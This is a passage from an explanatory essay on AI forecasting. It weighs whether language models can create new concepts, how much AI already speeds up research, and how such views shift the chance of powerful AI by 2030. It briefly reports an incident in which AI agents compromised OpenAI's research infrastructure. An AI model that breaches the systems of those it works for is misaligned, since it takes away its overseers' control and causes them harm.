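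OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. For example, agents that always succeeded at 60 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones would see their overall success rate rise from 23 to 46 percent if the share of easy tasks went from 26 to 72 percent. Such a large shift seems unlikely, since OpenAI had reported in September that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks, so at least some of the increase is probably real.

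The median researcher in an OpenAI survey would give up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep the agents. If a team's output were proportional to its size, this would mean agents make each person at least 1.7 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.6). This rough figure comes from a hypothetical question, but it is close to the doubling that Benson-Tilsen was prepared to accept.

Agents still play little part in deciding what to try. In September, high-level planning made up a very small share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers criticized the agents' research judgement. When the company examined ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the researchers credited them to people. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pre-training for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.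 One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than AI at coming up with ideas.

Anthropic similarly found that when people set the goal, Claude can do much better than they can. In one test, a model has to make a small AI training program run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

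Anthropic also gave a group of agents the open AI safety problem of how a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. Training the strong model on correct answers instead of the weak model's answers would improve its performance by a known amount. Two human researchers achieved 23 percent of that improvement in a week. The agents achieved 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-sized models.

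The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was progressing at twice its historical rate and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model. If both findings are right, AI has greatly sped up research without supplying its most important ideas, as Demski's argument requires.

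Outsiders can't fully check this result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, and its estimate falls to 1.4 times the historical rate when it includes models from other companies. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. So a shortage of rare ideas isn't yet holding back Anthropic's work. This is consistent with Benson-Tilsen's argument, which isn't about how fast companies can do their current work.

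### Choosing which experiments to run

Deciding what to try includes choosing a problem and choosing experiments that will help solve it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the second skill and the ability to draw the right conclusions from the results.

They created eight AI research tasks with no published solutions. A sample task, which they left out of the final test, was to select the best training text for a small model from a large collection of web pages in nine languages. The model under test designed each experiment and read the results, but a separate agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code for every participant, so better programming couldn't raise anyone's score. Each participant could use one chip for 40 hours.

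Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, many from leading AI companies, and paid them to study the relevant research before attempting the tasks. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. If the best expert needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needed 10, the model's efficiency was 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest efficiency, 2.3, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that. Their final scores had improved more slowly and without accelerating, so the main improvement in newer models is that they reach a good result sooner.

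In the example of the 100-day project, being 2.3 times as efficient would cut the experiments from 25 days to about 11. With programming down to one day, the project would take 37 days, so research would go 2.7 times as fast. Deciding what to try would take 25 of those 37 days, or about two-thirds, although AI could also shorten the part spent choosing experiments.

The tasks were easier than most research in one important way, because participants could usually see a reliable score for each attempt within minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The best experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, while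 Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

#### Is this the missing ability?

TasteVal tests how well a model investigates a problem that someone else has framed. Choosing experiments well is part of discovery, but Benson-Tilsen thinks a different ability is missing. An astronomer who assumed that planets move in combinations of circles could choose observations well and keep refining the circles without ever thinking of an ellipse.

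Jaffe and Sherburn looked for new ideas directly. They had Claude Fable 5.0 search the research literature and classify 540 of the models' chosen solutions. Some solutions only tuned a known method, others combined known parts, and a few changed one of the parts. A solution counted as "invented" if at least one of its parts was not in the literature. None of the 540 qualified, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts.

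None of the experts' solutions counted as invented either. Of their solutions, 72 percent combined known parts, 20 percent tuned a known method and 8 percent changed a part. So the result can't show that models are less inventive than people. It may only show that nobody needs a new idea to do well on 40-hour tasks of this kind. But it also shows that a model can outperform experts at a useful part of AI research by tuning and combining known methods.

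TasteVal's results could shorten timeline estimates considerably if the trend applies to AI research as a whole. Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Project's model, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. Benson-Tilsen would reject its assumption that the untested parts of research taste, including the choice of problems, improve as fast as the tested ones.

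They also used their trend in an economic model of self-improving AI. Progress sustained itself over most of the plausible range when AI did all the research. If a third of the research budget still went to people, it did so only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending. As in Benson-Tilsen's example, a fairly small human share makes a large difference.

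### Playing whack-a-mole

Benson-Tilsen can name a weakness of language models, and Demski can usually suggest a fix. At a live debate between them, an audience member named Mateusz compared this to whack-a-mole. People worried about AI risk make the same comparison when an optimist answers each danger with a separate fix. They say that dangers nobody has thought of will follow, so safety needs a systematic solution. Mateusz argued that Demski should likewise expect language models to have weaknesses nobody has described yet. To be confident in short timelines, he would need an understanding of intelligence general enough to cover those weaknesses too.

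Demski replied that once AI is superintelligent, the first safety problem people miss could kill them. But when developers fail to give a model some ability, they can try again, so they are playing "whack-a-mole with infinite retries".

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks unknown weaknesses make AGI impossible. It is less helpful for a forecast, which depends on how long the retries take. If there are 12 unknown weaknesses and each takes six months to fix, developers will need six years if they fix them one at a time, or 18 months if they can work on four at once. But if one weakness takes 30 years to fix, they will need at least 30 years, however quickly they fix the other 11.

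The retries may also become less frequent. Demski himself expects spending on computing power can't keep growing at its current rate beyond 2030 unless something extreme happens, so he thinks the yearly chance of superintelligence will fall sharply if it hasn't arrived by then.

Developers also have to notice a weakness before they can fix it. A benchmark such as ARC-AGI quickly shows that a model can't solve a certain kind of puzzle. But a model could do well on most benchmarks without creating a concept, because most tasks need only concepts that people already have.

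Demski also replies that people don't have to fix every weakness themselves, but only make AI good enough at AI research to fix the rest. This works if the remaining weaknesses can be fixed by tuning and combining known methods. If the main weakness is an inability to create concepts, and fixing it requires a new concept, the AI could be stuck until a person thought of one.

There may be a way around this, because AI systems are already good at improving measurable results. A company could withhold a set of known concepts from the training data of many small models, then have agents search for training methods that help the models rediscover more of them. The agents would have a score to improve, even if they couldn't specify the missing idea in advance. Keeping the withheld concepts out of the data would be hard, and a method that worked on small models might not work on large ones. But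 the search would at least target the ability that Benson-Tilsen thinks companies are neglecting.

### Power from existing concepts

AI could also become dangerous or transform society without anyone finding the missing ideas. Demski and Benson-Tilsen agree that it could become dangerous this way. Demski thinks an AI would be dangerous if it could deduce everything that follows from what humans already know, and Benson-Tilsen thinks a narrow program for atomically precise manufacturing would be dangerous.

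Computer security is the clearest current example. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a project to protect important systems. Defenders now have more trouble fixing flaws quickly enough than finding them. Most serious vulnerabilities are new cases of familiar mistakes, such as a program writing past the end of the memory set aside for it. A model can find thousands of them without creating a new concept, and an attacker with a similar model could do the same.

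AI agents can also cause harm without human attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a service it used for training and stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks.

The economic effects could be large too. Anthropic expects major changes even if models never improve again, because a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. If AI development becomes mostly automated but people still set the directions and judge the results, it thinks 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these forecasts because it sells the models. Writing more code also doesn't always mean getting more done. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company considers that "almost certainly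 an overstatement" of their gain in productivity.

A system like this might count as Legg's minimal AGI, but it would probably fail Hassabis's Einstein Test, and Benson-Tilsen wouldn't call it AGI. Doubts that AI can create concepts are therefore a much better reason to expect a late date for Benson-Tilsen's kind of AGI than for mass automation or serious attacks on computer systems.

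## How the dispute changes a forecast

A forecaster who wants the probability that powerful AI will arrive by 2030 can split the question according to whether current methods are good enough to produce it:

P(by 2030) = p × A + (1 − p) × B

Here p is the chance that current methods suffice, A is the chance of arrival by 2030 if they do, and B is that chance if they don't. A is below 100 percent because methods that suffice in principle may still need more time or more chips. B is above zero because somebody may find the missing method soon.

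Suppose A is 70 percent and B is 10 percent. Someone who thinks language models are starting to create concepts might set p at 0.6, which gives 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46 percent. Someone who thinks they can't do this might set p at 0.1, which gives 16 percent. The first forecast is almost three times the second, even though the two people disagree only about p.

The forecasts would be closer together if AI could speed up the search for a missing method. Raising B to 30 percent gives forecasts of 54 and 34 percent. The sceptic's forecast more than doubles, although her opinion of language models hasn't changed. These numbers illustrate Demski's argument that AI doesn't need to be creative. The forecast's target also matters, because someone who doubts that language models can create new concepts could still set p high for Legg's minimal AGI.

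Forecasters disagree about A and B as well as p. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has put the chance of AGI by 2030 at around 0.5 or 1 percent. With B at 10 percent, no value of p gives a forecast below 10 percent, so he must think that if any ideas are missing, a few years will almost certainly not be enough to find them. Demski's forecast of 60 percent would require a p of 83 percent with the same A and B.

People also need to agree on what counts as a current method. Demski wrote in July 2025 that if training runs grew 568-fold over the next five years and nothing else changed, he would give superintelligence no more than a 10 percent chance by 2030. His higher figures relied on one or two further major changes in training. If Demski counted those changes as current methods and Benson-Tilsen counted them as new ones, they could give very different values of p while expecting the same events.

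### Counting the missing ideas

Benson-Tilsen's suggestion for modelling the wait, the Erlang distribution, gives a way to estimate B. Suppose that AI needs k more ideas and that people find them at random times, at an average rate of r per year. The chance that they have found all k after t years is:

P = 1 − e^(−rt) × [1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + … + (rt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

The part after the minus sign adds up the chances that people have found exactly 0, 1, 2, and so on up to k − 1 of the ideas. If they find one idea every five years on average, rt is 1 after five years. The chance of finding all the missing ideas in that time is 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent, if one is missing, and 1 − 2.5/e, or 8 percent, if three are.

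The table shows how the five-year chance changes if AI helps people find ideas faster. The numbers are illustrations.

| Missing ideas | One every 5 years | Twice as fast | Three times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 86% | 95% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% | 80% |
| 3 | 8% | 32% | 58% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5% | 18% |

Whether AI can speed up the search matters a lot to someone who thinks three ideas are missing. Tripling the rate of discovery raises the chance of finding all three within five years from 8 to 58 percent. Doubling it, which Benson-Tilsen was willing to consider, raises the chance to 32 percent. The speedup matters less to someone who thinks only one idea is missing, because people will probably find it within five years anyway.

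Nobody knows how many ideas are missing, so Benson-Tilsen proposed mixing several Erlang distributions. If the four cases in the table are equally likely, the five-year chance at the slowest rate is about 25 percent, three times the chance if exactly three ideas are missing, although the average number missing is close to three. Most of the 25 percent comes from the possibility that only one idea is missing.

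This makes it hard to be both very unsure about what is missing and very sure that finding it will take a long time. Benson-Tilsen argues that we should spread our probability over many decades because we know little about how many ideas intelligence needs. But with the same four possibilities, the five-year chance falls to 2.5 percent only if people find one idea every 50 years. An estimate as low as his therefore requires a strong view about how rarely people find these ideas, or about how many are missing.

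The model leaves out the time it takes to turn the last idea into a working system. If that takes two years, people have only three of the five years to find the ideas, and the chance with one idea missing falls from 63 to 45 percent. The rate at which people find ideas may also change. Benson-Tilsen would adjust it for the number of people doing original research on intelligence, which he thinks has grown much more slowly than the number of people working on AI.

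### How long a new method would take

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) takes a different route to the same quantity. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AGI needs a new paradigm, and asks how long one usually takes to appear. His answer relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If T years have passed since the last advance of a given size, his estimates fit this formula:

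chance of waiting more than t years = T ÷ (T + t)

The transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine more years, with a 25 percent chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, his median is 16 years, with a 25 percent chance that it comes within about five. He concludes that even people who think language models are a dead end should take AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s seriously.

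The same formula gives a 31 percent chance of a new method within four years for an advance as big as the transformer, and 20 percent for one as big as deep learning. These would be estimates of B for the end of 2030 if companies could use the new method immediately. Alexander thinks they could use it almost immediately. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he says that companies spent most of that time scaling up and that they now have the chips. If companies still needed two years to put the method to use, the estimates would fall to 18 and 11 percent, close to the 10 percent in the first example.

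The answer depends heavily on which past advance one picks. Alexander's list also includes the reasoning models of 2024. If AGI needs only another advance of that size, the median wait is two years. If it needs something as fundamental as the neural network, which dates from the 1950s, the median is about 70 years. We can use Lindy's Law to turn an opinion about how deep the missing idea is into a date, but not to check whether the opinion is right. The next great method also may not supply the particular ability that AI lacks.

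Alexander argues that even if easy ideas run out, the time between advances usually stays about constant because fields also gain researchers, and that AI research has gained them unusually fast. Benson-Tilsen had argued in 2023 that many of these new researchers vary and scale up existing ideas, and that adding people can barely speed up a series of insights when each depends on the one before.

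The history of belief propagation gives some support to both sides. This algorithm, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1982, calculates probabilities in a network of connected uncertain facts by passing messages between neighbours. Steven Byrnes pointed out that a 1960s mainframe could have run it, so a lack of computing power did not delay it, and he doubts that tireless automated programmers would have produced it sooner. But Radford Neal replied that Robert Gallager had published the same algorithm in 1962 for correcting errors in transmitted data. Neal recognized the match in 1996, and an AI system that had read both literatures might have noticed it sooner. Some of the ideas AI needs may likewise already exist in other fields, where an AI could find them by recombining existing work, though nobody knows how many.

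*New Paradigms Won't Save You* also argues that a new paradigm might not delay progress much. Companies have no reason to risk trying one while larger language models keep getting better. If those improvements stop, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have, and then progress resumes from where it stopped. He therefore thinks the best forecast comes from extending the current trend, even if language models never become AGI.

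Benson-Tilsen compares this kind of reasoning to seeing the number of horses pulling a carriage double from one to two to four to eight, and concluding that a horse-drawn carriage will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only because people invented several other technologies. He and Alexander agree that progress can outlast any one method, but disagree about how long the gap between one method and the next would be. A gap of a few months requires that somebody has already proposed a suitable replacement, which Benson-Tilsen doubts.

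### Why the yearly chance may fall after 2030

Demski's forecast has a short scenario and a long one, with a dip in probability between them, because he expects the yearly chance of superintelligence to fall sharply if it hasn't arrived by 2030. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen found this strange. He could understand giving AGI a 10 percent chance every year, but not expecting it either very soon or decades later, since companies might need just a little more work on their algorithms, or somewhat more than that.

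Part of Demski's answer is that a failure to reach powerful AI would be evidence against current methods. With the numbers from the first example, current methods suffice in 60 of 100 possible futures. Powerful AI arrives by the end of 2030 in 42 of those, leaving 18 without it. Current methods don't suffice in the other 40 futures, but powerful AI still arrives by then in four, leaving 36 without it. Current methods therefore suffice in only 18 of the 54 futures without powerful AI, so if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, p falls from 60 to 33 percent.

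The rest of his answer concerns computing power and relies on Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). Nesov calculated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 160-fold every four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Cheaper computing accounts for a factor of only about 1.4 a year, and the rest comes from bigger budgets. A leading training system cost $4 to $5 billion in 2024. Nesov put the 2026 equivalent at $22 to $28 billion, and on the same trend one would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He thought companies probably could not afford the 2030 system unless AI had become far more capable by then.

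If budgets stop growing, computing power will grow only as fast as it gets cheaper. A tenfold increase would then take almost seven years instead of less than two. Nesov estimated that computing power would grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and that another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

A slowdown like this can change a median date without changing the forecast for 2030. A 30 percent chance over the five years to mid-2030 is about 7 percent a year. If that rate continued, the median would be early in 2035. If it dropped to 3 percent a year from mid-2030, the median would be about 2041. Demski ended the debate at about 30 percent by 2030. Companies had made a major change in training only about once every two years, which left time for one or two more before money ran short, and he wasn't sure that would be enough.

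#### Has the money run out?

At the end of 2026, spending on AI computing was still rising steeply, and Nesov had softened his forecast. He now thought it more likely that AI companies would earn $100 billion a year before 2030, and plausible that they would earn a trillion by 2030 to 2032. He also found that Nvidia's next chips would do two to four times as much work per unit of electricity as he had expected, so a smaller site could keep up with the trend. He now gives AGI roughly a 10 percent chance each year from 2027 to 2032, and lower chances after that, with a median of 2032 or 2033. His estimates decline gradually, without the sharp drop that Demski described.

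Spending still can't grow this fast for long. If the cost of a leading system kept rising at the pace Nesov measured, one system would cost about $10 trillion in 2033, roughly a third of what the American economy produces in a year. His date for the slowdown may have been too early, but budgets will have to grow more slowly at some point in the 2030s.

Progress may slow less than growth in computing power does, because algorithms also improve. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain each year. Multiplying this by the growth in computing power gives about a tenfold gain each year now, and about a fourfold gain after budgets stop growing. But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so slower growth in computing power would probably reduce the 2.8-fold gain too. One reply to *Slowdown After 2028* estimated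 that if growth in computing power slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because companies take time to make full use of the chips they have.

### Does success at familiar tasks predict new concepts?

These calculations all depend on p, and many people set it high because AI keeps getting better at almost everything. Benson-Tilsen tried to write out their reasoning. In his version, they argue that AI systems keep learning to do new tasks. The systems may do much worse at truly novel tasks, but these people expect current research to fix that soon because the range of tasks AI can do has kept growing. He objected that the last step needs a justification that nobody states: "WHAT JUSTIFIES THIS INDUCTION??"

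Demski had opened with a simple version of the trend. He judged that GPT-1 (2018) wrote like an elementary school pupil, GPT-3 (2020) like a high school student, GPT-4 (2023) like an undergraduate and Claude 3 Opus (2024) like a graduate student. He said it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at about the human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from human-written text. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

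He still expected the trend to continue, because he thought companies could fix failures at novel tasks by changing the models' size or training. People keep making benchmarks that expose such failures, and companies keep improving their models until they pass.

The two men continued the argument with an analogy to water rising behind a dam. Demski said the water had risen exponentially from under an inch to several feet, so it was reasonable to worry that it would soon spill over. Benson-Tilsen replied that it had risen because somebody had opened another dam upstream, which was now fully open. He meant that companies had made their gains by using up the store of human text. Demski answered that the water already released might burst a second dam. He said an AI that merely collected every published research idea and turned the best ones into working code could set off a wave of progress.

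The proofs of 2026 count against the idea that progress would stall once models ran out of human text to learn from. Models proved things in mathematics that no human had proved, so their progress there depended on something besides human text. Benson-Tilsen had allowed that there were other sources of progress, still blocked, and that some might open up. But proofs can be checked automatically, and the trend in mathematics doesn't show how fast models will improve at work that lacks an automatic check.

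#### Mixing abilities together

Benson-Tilsen's example of the search engine that returns a poem also shows how treating all abilities as one quantity can mislead forecasters. Anyone who plotted "what a computer can produce when I type a few words" would have seen a huge jump when search engines appeared, but they would have learned nothing about computers' ability to write by extending the line. He accepts that extrapolating such broad trends can work for something like the whole economy. But economic trends don't point to AGI within two or ten years, so anyone who names such a date must be relying on a theory about what drives progress in AI.

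Daniel Kokotajlo replied that he did not treat all abilities as one. He said experts had repeatedly named something language models could never do without a new paradigm, and the models had done it a year or two later. He asked Benson-Tilsen whether the missing ability was all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. If it was a matter of degree, models might already have been gaining it.

A sceptic cannot easily avoid that question, because models can meet the conditions for creating a concept to different degrees, and they have clearly made some progress since 2023. But hardly anyone has measured how often models create concepts, so there is still too little data to extrapolate a trend.

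A programmer who used language models every day pointed out that companies improve models fastest on what they can measure, so progress on benchmarks will overstate progress on everything else. Suppose models take two years to go from 20 to 80 percent on a benchmark, and some unmeasured skill improves a quarter as fast. That skill would take eight years to make the same gain, and a forecaster who watched only the benchmark would expect the gain six years too early.

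### Revising the forecast

Bayes' rule shows how far a new result should move p. To keep the example simple, suppose that current methods suffice for powerful AI if they can create concepts, and not otherwise. Then:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if models can create concepts ÷ chance of the result if they can't)

Suppose Ana and Ben both start with p at 30 percent, which is odds of 3 to 7. An AI system then proves a famous theorem. Both had thought this 60 percent likely if models could create concepts. If models couldn't, Ana had thought it only 10 percent likely, because she believed such theorems needed new ideas, while Ben had thought it 40 percent likely, because he believed a long enough search through known ideas might find a proof.

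| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the proof if models can create concepts | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of the proof if they can't | 10% | 40% |
| How much the odds grow | 6 times | 1.5 times |
| p before the proof | 30% | 30% |
| p after the proof | 72% | 39% |
| Forecast for 2030 before | 28% | 28% |
| Forecast for 2030 after | 53% | 33% |

The last two rows again use 70 percent for A and 10 percent for B. Ana and Ben started with the same forecast, saw the same proof and reasoned correctly, but their forecasts end up 20 percentage points apart. They would need to agree on how much a search through known ideas can do before they could agree on what the proof showed.

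If no proof had appeared by the date they had in mind, Ana's p would also have fallen further, to 16 percent, while Ben's would have fallen only to 22 percent. Anyone who thinks a success would be strong evidence has to count a failure as evidence too.

Benson-Tilsen's missing update amounts to the claim that Ana's 10 percent was too low. That may well be true, and she can learn it by reading the proof. But if she raises the number to 60 percent merely because the proof exists, her two chances become equal and the proof can't change her p.

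### Tests that both sides accept

In 2025, Demski asked Tsvi Benson-Tilsen for concrete predictions. Besides his prediction about mathematical concepts, Benson-Tilsen said that language models probably wouldn't do insightful science on their own in the next few years, or match the performance of 2025 models with 300 times less training data. He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less.

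The prediction about data shows how hard it is to write a good test. Benson-Tilsen imagined a researcher who trains a small model on the internal activity of a large one. The small model might do well with very little data, but only because the large model had already learned from trillions of tokens. This result would meet the wording of the test without showing that AI had become better at learning. If Benson-Tilsen rejected it, people would accuse him of changing the test after the fact.

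Concepts are harder still to test. Benchmarks need short tasks with clear answers, but a concept may take years to prove useful, and experts may disagree about whether it is new. Creating concepts may also turn out to be the wrong test. Benson-Tilsen told a reader that AI solutions to some of Erdős's open problems had changed his mind very little. He said he would be surprised if mathematicians began taking many concepts from models' reasoning and using them in further theory. But even that might not amaze him, he said, because some concepts of this kind could turn out to be easy to find.

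His caution is reasonable, but other people can't tell how much any result would change his mind unless he gives rough probabilities. Suppose the test is whether, by the end of 2029, mathematicians have used at least five AI-invented definitions in 20 papers each. A sceptic with p at 10 percent might give this a 50 percent chance if models can create concepts and a 5 percent chance if they can't. Her p would then rise to 53 percent if it happened and fall to about 6 percent if it didn't. Giving these numbers in advance would settle how much she should update, though she could still dispute whether a given definition counted.

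A sceptical reader of the debate showed that this can work for other abilities. He thought the models of 2025 were hopeless at acting on their own, citing an experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine business badly. When asked, he said a time horizon of more than 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would change his mind. METR's corrected estimate for a model released early in 2026 is about 12 hours. He might say that METR's tasks aren't realistic enough, but his test was specific enough for others to check within a year.

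People can't always enforce such agreements with money. Another participant in these discussions turned down a bet on AGI arriving soon because it would be unfair to the other side. He thought early AGI would probably kill everyone, so he would never have to pay if he lost. Tests that people can settle in the next year or two avoid this problem, and forecasters can stake their reputations instead of money on them.

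### Short plans and long plans

Benson-Tilsen makes the argument mainly to change how people who worry about AI risk spend their time. He thinks they put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years. When he proposes projects that would take decades, people usually say they aren't interested because AGI will come first.

He argues that this would be a mistake even if their forecasts were right. Suppose AGI has a 70 percent chance of arriving within ten years, and 100 donors each support whichever kind of plan seems more likely to matter. All 100 choose short plans, and nobody prepares for the other 30 percent. But each extra donor to a plan usually adds less than the one before. If four times as many donors made a plan only twice as useful, the best division would be about 84 donors for short plans and 16 for long ones, which would do about 9 percent more good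 than putting everything into short plans. These numbers are invented, but the best share for long plans is above zero as long as the first few donors to a neglected plan do the most good.

The mixture at the start leads to a similar conclusion. Even the optimist who sets p at 0.6 gives a 54 percent chance that powerful AI will arrive after 2030. Forecasts have moved earlier since Benson-Tilsen first made his case, which weakens his argument, but anyone planning a project that needs 20 years can't wait until the dispute is settled to start.

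His preferred long plan is to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people could work out how to make AI safe. He thinks that starting this a year sooner could be almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year. He prefers long plans partly because he believes nobody could make AGI safe within five years. He therefore considers short plans nearly hopeless, apart from efforts to stop AGI research altogether. Someone who shared his forecast but thought safety research could succeed quickly would put much more into short plans than he does.
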